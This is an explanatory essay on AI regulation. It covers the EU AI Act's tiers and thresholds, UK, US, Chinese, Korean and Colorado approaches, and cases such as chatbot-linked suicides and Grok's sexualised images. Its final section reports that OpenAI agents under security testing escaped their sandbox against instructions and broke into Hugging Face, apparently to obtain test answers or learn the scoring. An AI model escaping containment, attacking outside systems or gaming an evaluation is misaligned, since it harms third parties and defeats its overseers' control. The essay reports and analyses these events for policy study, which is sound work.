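| Banned | Reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, marking exams, many medical devices | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and adequate accuracy |
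| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No specific safety duties |

Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, calls this arrangement a "ladder". The alternatives are a "switch", which treats everything that counts as AI alike, and a "matrix", which weighs several features at once, such as the data, the type of model and the social setting.

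The chapter on general-purpose models is outside the risk tiers because its duties depend on the model itself. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, it covers these models however their developers release them. The AI Act is therefore an overarching statute that combines a list of uses with rules for developers.

### One model, from training to a hiring tool

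Suppose a developer trains a language model with 500 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment, so the total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm across the EU). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets this condition. The developer may argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

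The threshold is easy to check but measures danger only roughly. In January 2025, the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled leading American models. Training its base model used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion fragments, which by the same formula comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

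Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, large or small. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Howell's complaint that open models escape most risk-management duties is therefore wrong about the largest models. Article 54 requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

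Our model is above the threshold, so Article 55 also applies. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

Suppose a software company rents the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of any training data, keep records, and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. The company then assesses its own work, declares that the tool complies, and registers it in an EU database, without needing a regulator's approval. The employer that buys the tool must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is in use.

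The software company depends on the model's developer for much of the information it needs, so the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide. For hiring tools, this duty starts in December 2027, and either company can then be fined for breaching it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a software company that retrains the model normally becomes the legal provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few companies that adapt a model would reach that level.

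A recruiter could avoid the software company by pasting applications into a general chatbot. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. The chatbot's developer does not have to help if it has clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The duties then fall on the employer, which knows least about the model and may not realise it has them. The person with chest pain who asks the same chatbot is outside these rules, because the Act does not treat private individuals as deployers.

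### How precautionary is the Act?

Howell traces the AI Act to the precautionary principle, but the Act never names it. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers the internal market, while the principle appears in the treaty's article on the environment. The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that works better for harms that can be estimated than for those nobody has foreseen.

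The precautionary principle appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) recognises the principle's "important role", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The practical consequence is modest. Developers looking for systemic risks should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading, as well as what today's models can do.

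The Code's procedure is more demanding than that recital suggests. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must also estimate when it will build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and give an unredacted copy of its safety framework to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces this part of the Act.

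The developer both sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. Other commitments concern how the company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one that requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility, from oversight by senior bodies to independent assurance. Good management may make a model safer, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

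Before release, the Act requires the following:

| Product | What must happen before release | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller general-purpose model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary | The developer |
| Model with systemic risk | Testing, risk assessment and safeguards as well | The developer |
| Hiring tool | An assessment against the high-risk requirements | The company that makes the tool |
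| Facial recognition in public places | The same kind of assessment | An outside body, unless the company has fully applied official technical standards |
| Symptom checker sold as a medical device | An assessment under medical-device law, with the AI requirements added | Usually an outside body |

The strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the maker, is clearest in the last row, where it comes from medical-device law. Even the outside checks do not require proof that a product will never do harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only listed high-risk uses that can require an outside assessor.

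The Act mostly applies a weak form of precaution to language models. The developer has to produce evidence, but the Commission has to find a reason to stop a release, though not proof of harm. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand safeguards once an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Hawaii's failed 2024 bill was much stricter because it required proof of safety in advance.

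### What is in force, and what legislators delayed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. On 27 July, six days before the deadline, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, with two more years for models already on the market |
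| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

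A hiring tool that is on sale before December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Developers often retire old language models, so a great deal could depend on whether replacing the model inside the tool counts as a significant change.

The delay happened mainly because companies did not know what compliance required. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish this work by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. In July 2026 the amending regulation listed late standards among the reasons for postponement. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that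 the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still drafts that month.

National governments were late too. They were supposed to name a contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. The AI Office will supervise a hiring tool if the same company or corporate group trained the model and built the tool, or if the tool is part of an online platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large.

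Besides changing dates, the Digital Omnibus replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It let small companies run simpler quality-management systems and gave countries another year, until August 2027, to open regulatory sandboxes. Under what it calls a "sectoral approach", machinery law will contain the AI requirements for machines. For the eleven other product laws in the same group, including the one on medical devices, the Commission can remove AI duties that duplicate existing ones, provided that protection does not fall.

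The new ban on sexual images, by contrast, covers both systems made to produce them and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company cannot avoid the ban by saying it intended its image generator for something else. For this one harm, legislators were able to address the weakness of sorting AI by intended use because they knew exactly which output they wanted to prevent.

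### The first use of the new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office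 very cooperative before the requests.

The incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations soon tested these powers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relying on Euronews, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

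Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The Code of Practice covers development before release, and both companies have signed it, but it is voluntary. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules for developers have a gap at the stage when a dangerous ability may first appear.

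By early December the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these powers. Four months is too short to judge the powers, but the requests show that the Act lets a regulator ask for evidence without first proving harm, which the American chemicals law of 1976 failed to do.

Participation in the Code has been fairly broad. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

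### What do companies say about the burden?

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, is the most detailed study of how companies experience the Act. In September and October 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil-society groups, chosen to cover a range of views and industries, including banking, healthcare and manufacturing. They then held a workshop with 15 people. Two researchers grouped similar remarks in the transcripts into themes, without starting from a theory to test.

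Most participants supported the Act's aims, and companies generally liked the idea of matching duties to risk but struggled to apply it. Some could not tell whether their product was high-risk, or who was responsible when several companies had contributed to it. Companies in regulated industries complained that they had to document the same thing under two laws with different definitions. Participants also described longer development times, wary investors, and companies that avoided high-risk products or chose not to comply. Civil-society groups worried more about loopholes, especially in rules on biometric surveillance.

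Hacker and colleagues conclude that the EU should keep the Act and its common rules but put more of its high-risk requirements into the laws for each sector. Medical-device law, for example, would contain the AI requirements for medical devices, and the device regulator would enforce them. They also suggest a separate law on AI in employment and propose clearer duties for developers of general-purpose models and for companies that modify them. The Digital Omnibus later adopted the sectoral approach only for machinery.

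Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. The study had support from the German AI Association, whose members would benefit from lighter duties, although the researchers also interviewed critics of the industry. The main limitation is that the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so participants were mostly describing their preparations and worries. The complaints about overlapping laws are the most convincing, because anyone can compare the texts, and the EU's legislators accepted that machinery law and the AI Act might overlap.

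For the same reason, nobody has measured what the high-risk duties cost. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission predicted that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality-management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A company with 50 AI products could spread that cost across them, but a start-up with one product worth €170,000 would spend more on the management system than the product is worth.

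These predictions explain the complaints of small companies better than they explain the total burden, since many medical-device makers and banks already have such systems. In 2026 the EU's legislators wrote that the burden was "heavier than expected" but gave no figure.

### Does the law need constant amendment?

Pagallo argues that a law on technology should neither hold back innovation nor need frequent revision, and thinks the AI Act is likely to need frequent revision. Two earlier European laws had this problem. The EU adopted rules for electronic money in 2000, but services such as PayPal soon made them obsolete, and a new directive replaced them in 2009. Rules adopted in 2008 left most drones to national authorities, whose rules varied so much that the EU had to write common ones in 2018.

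The usual remedy is technological neutrality, which means writing a law that applies in the same way to any technology. The Commission's first draft aimed for this by regulating uses. But language models made the draft incomplete before it became law, and legislators had to invent the category of systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force, only partly supports Pagallo. Most of the amendments deal with late standards, overlapping laws and the capacity of small companies, and a technologically neutral law would have needed them too. The ban on sexual images is a better example of Pagallo's problem, because legislators were responding to a use of AI that had spread quickly.

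The Act can also be updated without a new law. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament or national governments, and it can add new high-risk uses within the areas the Act already lists. Experts wrote the Code and can revise it faster than legislators can revise a statute. But this flexibility means a developer cannot be sure that a model below the threshold today will still be below it next year.

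Without the AI Act, Europe might have had 27 sets of national rules. The Act's first recital, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, cites this risk as a reason for a common law. The Act stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless it allows them. The risk was realistic, since Italy's privacy regulator had ordered a halt to ChatGPT in March 2023. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had met some of the regulator's demands. Some of the people Hacker and colleagues interviewed also preferred EU-wide rules to national ones.

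Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, go further and argue that the Act helps innovation. Clear rules let companies invest with more confidence, and customers may trust a product more if they know it meets a common requirement. Regulators also will not fine a company for what it does in a sandbox if it follows the agreed plan in good faith.

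These benefits are plausible, but Eguiluz and colleagues support them mainly with analogies to medicines and aviation, not with data on AI companies. The delays have also weakened the argument. Eguiluz and colleagues expected every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, but that deadline has been moved back a year. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 has gained little from it, while a competitor that waited has saved the expense. With a common law, companies can be certain which rules apply across the EU, but they can't be certain how to comply until the law is stable and its standards are finished.

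The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on time, and so did their enforcement, but legislators had to postpone the duties for its list of high-risk uses. The general-purpose duties affect a small number of companies and have a single regulator and a Code that experts wrote in under a year. The high-risk duties affect thousands of companies in many industries and need technical standards and authorities in 27 countries. The postponement is some evidence against Howell's view that rules for specific uses suit language models better than general ones. It also supports Hacker and colleagues, since a medical-device regulator already has the staff, standards and inspectors that an entirely new AI authority lacks.

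### South Korea and Colorado

Two other broad statutes had trouble with the same kind of duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties for "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label its output. Safety duties apply to the most powerful models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

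The Korean law is broad but mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea put its whole statute into force sooner than the EU did, partly because Korea requires less of companies and punishes them less. Nobody yet knows how well companies will obey the law once fines are possible.

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 covered decisions with serious consequences in areas including employment, housing, lending and healthcare. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers had to assess the effects of their systems. The law set no special duties for powerful general-purpose models. It would have covered the hiring tool but not, in most cases, a chatbot that only answers questions.

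The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new version keeps notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and the opportunity for human review, but drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments.

| | EU | South Korea | Colorado |
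|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for uses such as hiring | From December 2027 | In force, without fines for now | Narrower version from January 2027 |
| Duties for the most powerful models | In force above 10²⁵ operations | In force above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Main change since adoption | Delay and partial move to sectoral rules | Grace period for fines | Repeal and replacement |

Colorado's retreat is weak evidence against broad laws as such, because its legislators removed the most expensive duties but the replacement law still covers several sectors. In all three places, the duties that survived most easily were cheap ones, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine.

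## How well do case-by-case rules and existing law cover language models?

The United Kingdom has neither a general AI statute nor an AI regulator. In 2023 its government asked existing regulators to apply the laws they already enforced, guided by five non-binding principles, including safety and fairness. The United States and China also rely mainly on separate rules, but their regulators have very different powers.

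### Britain's thirteen regulators

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. For a symptom checker, the medicines regulator would examine the medical claims, the Information Commissioner's Office would examine the handling of patients' data, and the Competition and Markets Authority would examine any misleading sales pitch. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs and peers in February 2026 that existing laws apply whether or not a technology is AI, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

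The committee disagreed. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings and finds the law "patchy and confused".

Suppose a British employer buys the hiring tool from the EU example. No regulator can test the tool or block its release before it goes on sale, according to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, sees new models only if their developers agree. Once the tool is in use, a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked them, and the employer may be unable to explain the ranking. Developers can also pass liability on to employers, who know less about the tool. The applicant then has to work out which regulator or court to approach, and by then a fault in the tool may have affected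 applicants to every other employer using it.

The claim about testing is slightly too broad, because many medical devices need an outside body's approval before sale in Britain. For most other uses, anyone can check the claim because it concerns legal powers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British law. The evidence about harm is weaker. Witnesses described real problems, such as software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason, but testimony cannot show how common these problems are or how often existing law remedies them.

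The human rights committee wants an AI bill with risk tiers, duties for everyone in the supply chain and a single regulator. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, which is the strong form of precaution. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee would also ban very powerful systems that might escape human control, and that it considers the EU's AI Act a useful starting point for duties on high-risk systems. The EU postponed those duties seven weeks before the committee published its report.

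The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill, and the government has set no timetable for one. In July 2024 it had promised a law on the most powerful models. Even that law might not have helped the job applicant, since a witness said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

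The British government is adding powers over AI to other legislation. In October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Burnham accepts that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

### What America's medicines regulator can test

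The United States has no general AI statute either. Federal agencies enforce older laws, and states add their own. Bowen and Lölfing, in *Patchwork vs Framework*, describe the EU's risk tiers as gates a product must pass to reach the market, and American tiers as triggers for enforcement afterwards. Medicine is the main exception, because the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

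The process works well for a device that performs one task. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and indicates whether the patient should be referred to a specialist. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at 10 clinics. The program correctly identified about 87% of those who needed a referral and 90% of those who did not, so the regulator knew both error rates before the program went on sale.

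Most AI devices face an easier test, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 43% of 521 authorised AI devices had no published clinical validation data. A specialist regulator may not require good evidence even when it knows what that evidence looks like.

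An open-ended chatbot fits this process badly, first because it may not count as a device. The law covers products that their makers intend for diagnosing or treating disease, and the main evidence of intent is what the maker claims. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. By the company's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. A small company that openly sells a symptom checker may therefore need the FDA's permission while a far more widely used chatbot does not.

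If the FDA reviewed a general chatbot, it would have to decide what to test. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in invented medical cases. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using its usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the reply. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. But the experiment is strong evidence that a regulator has to test the chatbot and its users together, which is hard when the chatbot has no defined purpose.

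Updates cause another difficulty. Since the end of 2022, US law has let medical device makers get advance approval for a plan of future changes, such as retraining scan-reading software on new images. A company that rents a language model may not know what the developer will change next month, so it cannot include that change in its plan.

### Companion chatbots and the states

For companion chatbots, states have moved faster than Congress. Besides Hawaii's law, early examples include:

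| State | What the law covers | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | AI used for therapy | A licensed professional must provide the therapy | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, November 2025 | Chatbots designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Regular reminders that the companion is artificial, and a response to signs of suicidal thoughts | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
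| California, January 2026 | Chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Disclosure, a suicide protocol and extra protection for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

These laws came within two years of the first widely reported death. They set precise requirements that a general duty of reasonable care would not specify, such as reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. But nobody has shown that such a reminder helps a lonely teenager, who may already know that the companion is artificial.

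The definitions matter because people also confide in chatbots that are not sold as companions. New York's definition uses the word "designed", so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law does not apply. California's uses "capable", which is broader and probably covers some general chatbots. The Texas law that Bowen and Lölfing describe is much narrower and depends on intent. It bans AI that is meant to incite self-harm, so it would not cover a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user because its training rewarded agreement.

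### From a death to a settlement

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She argued that the app was a defective product and that its makers had been negligent and had failed to warn users. The companies replied that the American constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech.

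In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge kept Google in the case partly because it might count as a component maker, so existing product liability law reached beyond the company that ran the service.

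Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms. The family waited nearly two years for a remedy, and no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. Other families cannot rely on the settlement as a precedent, although they can cite the judge's reasoning.

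Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August on similar grounds, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later. In its formal defence, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

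The companies changed their products well before any verdict, so the lawsuits and publicity seem to have done some good. Their effect is hard to separate from that of new state laws and a federal inquiry into seven chatbot companies, because all of these came within the same few months.

Lawsuits also reveal little about the size of the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have had such thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have found help through one. A court that examines one death at a time cannot tell whether chatbots help or harm more of these users. California's law should help a little, because from July 2027 companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

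### China's separate rules and shared registry

China regulates AI largely one technology at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on synthetic media such as deepfakes in January 2023, and those on generative AI services for the public in August 2023.

In early 2023, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the first two sets of rules with the EU's draft AI Act. The rules on recommendations limit price discrimination and the workloads that apps impose on delivery drivers. The rules on synthetic media require consent from anyone whose face or voice the software manipulates. Neither set of requirements would make sense for the other technology, which is a good reason to write them separately.

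But the rules share some tools, most importantly the algorithm registry, which the recommendation rules created and later rules reused. Companies must tell officials about such things as their training data sources and possible security risks. Officials can therefore compare systems across different uses without a general AI statute, and each new set of rules takes less work to write and run. Carnegie concluded that separate rules need common tools and that a general statute needs sectoral bodies to fill in the details.

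China's 2023 rules on generative AI added a safety assessment before launch for public chatbots that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to test them. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. Few other AI rules limit both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process. China's rules cover fewer subjects than the EU's but are stricter for public chatbots, which don't need official approval in Europe.

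Many of the requirements Chinese officials test for are political. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and recommendation services must "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Carnegie observed that some requirements are so vague that they mainly give officials power to demand whatever changes they want. A democracy could copy the registry without the censorship, but it should not expect to regulate as quickly, because Chinese regulators face little challenge in court. China's generative AI rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public.

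On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which are now exempt. The announcement may also mean a move towards a general statute. Carnegie had expected that separate AI rules might become the basis for one, as earlier internet rules did for the Cybersecurity Law. But the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, and none followed, so faster legislation may just mean more separate rules.

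### How quickly did existing law stop the Grok images?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

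Authorities responded within weeks, using laws that they already had:

| Authority | Existing law | What it did in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Rules on online content | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | Laws on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material | Opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI to stop two days later |
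| European Commission | Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms | Opened formal proceedings on 26 January |
| British and Irish data-protection regulators | Data-protection law | Opened investigations in February |

X limited the feature on its network to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it had disabled edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A mass harm thus drew a serious response in just over two weeks, far sooner than any new statute could have passed. The blocks, the threat of large fines and public anger probably all contributed, but nobody can say how much each mattered.

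The fix was incomplete. Reuters reported in February that its journalists still obtained sexualised images from Grok for 45 of 55 requests, including some that said the person did not consent. The formal investigations also moved much more slowly than the company. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after it began.

The British investigation also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers a chatbot only if it searches the internet or lets users share what it produces. Two chatbots that pose a similar risk can therefore have different legal duties. Ofcom could investigate X but not the separate Grok service in the same way, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains.

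Parliament has since given ministers the power to close this gap. Ministers opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 and plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, at least a year after the images spread. The gap affects many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) also found that children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship.

Grok was a favourable case for existing law because the images were public, legislatures had already banned many such images, and one company could change the software for all its users. Images made privately with a downloaded model would have been much harder to stop.

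### Expertise, gaps and duplicated work

Case-by-case rules can be quick and exact where a regulator already knows the harm and has power over the company. The FDA knows how to judge a retina scan, and Ofcom did not need a definition of AI to investigate illegal images. Older laws can also apply to companies further up the supply chain than legislators expected. In 2024 a federal judge let Derek Mobley's discrimination suit against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, had filed the suit in February 2023, so here too the remedy is slow.

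A narrow law, like a broad one, can fail because the regulator has too few staff or doesn't check for violations. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit of them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, but the law largely leaves employers to decide whether theirs counts. State auditors later examined 32 companies in which the city had found one possible breach, and they found at least 17 possible breaches.

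Differing laws create expensive duplicate work for companies. Bowen and Lölfing point out that a hiring tool is high-risk in the EU because it is on a list, while under Colorado's original law the classification depended on whether the tool contributed substantially to an important decision. A company has to classify the tool separately under each law and keep two sets of documents. The duties rarely contradict each other, though, and a company can often follow the strictest one everywhere. A general statute can also create duplication, as the EU's has for medical devices.

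Laws written for different problems sometimes conflict. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had promised those users that it would normally remove the conversations within 30 days, and European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. Laws on companion chatbots conflict with privacy more mildly, because a company has to monitor very private conversations to notice that a user is suicidal. A regulator responsible only for copyright, privacy or mental health may overlook the other interests involved.

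Separate laws also don't ensure that one regulator's findings reach the others. If a medical regulator discovers that a model becomes less accurate when its developer makes it sound more sympathetic, the finding matters just as much to regulators of AI companions, tutors and financial advice. China's registry deals with part of this problem. Britain has a forum where four of its digital regulators share work, but the forum has no power to make a developer report a fault that affects them all.

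Case-by-case rules work best when the harm is already defined, the product has a known purpose, victims or inspectors can notice the harm, and an identifiable company can fix it. Fraud, illegal images, discriminatory hiring and faulty medical devices meet these conditions reasonably well. Slow effects on users' mental health meet them less well, because it is hard to prove that a conversation caused an injury.

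In Britain and the United States, the rules on medical devices and illegal content do not cover a person with chest pain who asks a general chatbot for advice. The chatbot is not sold as a medical device, and advice can be wrong without being illegal. China's safety standard lists inaccurate medical information as a risk to assess before launch, so separate rules can cover this person if one of them applies to the chatbot itself.

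## Which rules cover dangers that arise before any particular use?

A case-by-case rule starts to apply when somebody puts a model to the use that the rule names. A model that is still in training, or that only its developer's staff can run, has no patients or job applicants, so a medical or employment regulator has nothing to inspect. This gap mattered little while unreleased models could not affect outsiders, but one did so in July 2026.

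### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, researchers switched off the filters that normally block such work and ran the agents in a sandbox, a test environment without internet access. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

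OpenAI had told the agents to hack but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the incident and about 700 in the attack itself. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs only that weekend, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, roughly ten days after the escape, when Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI.

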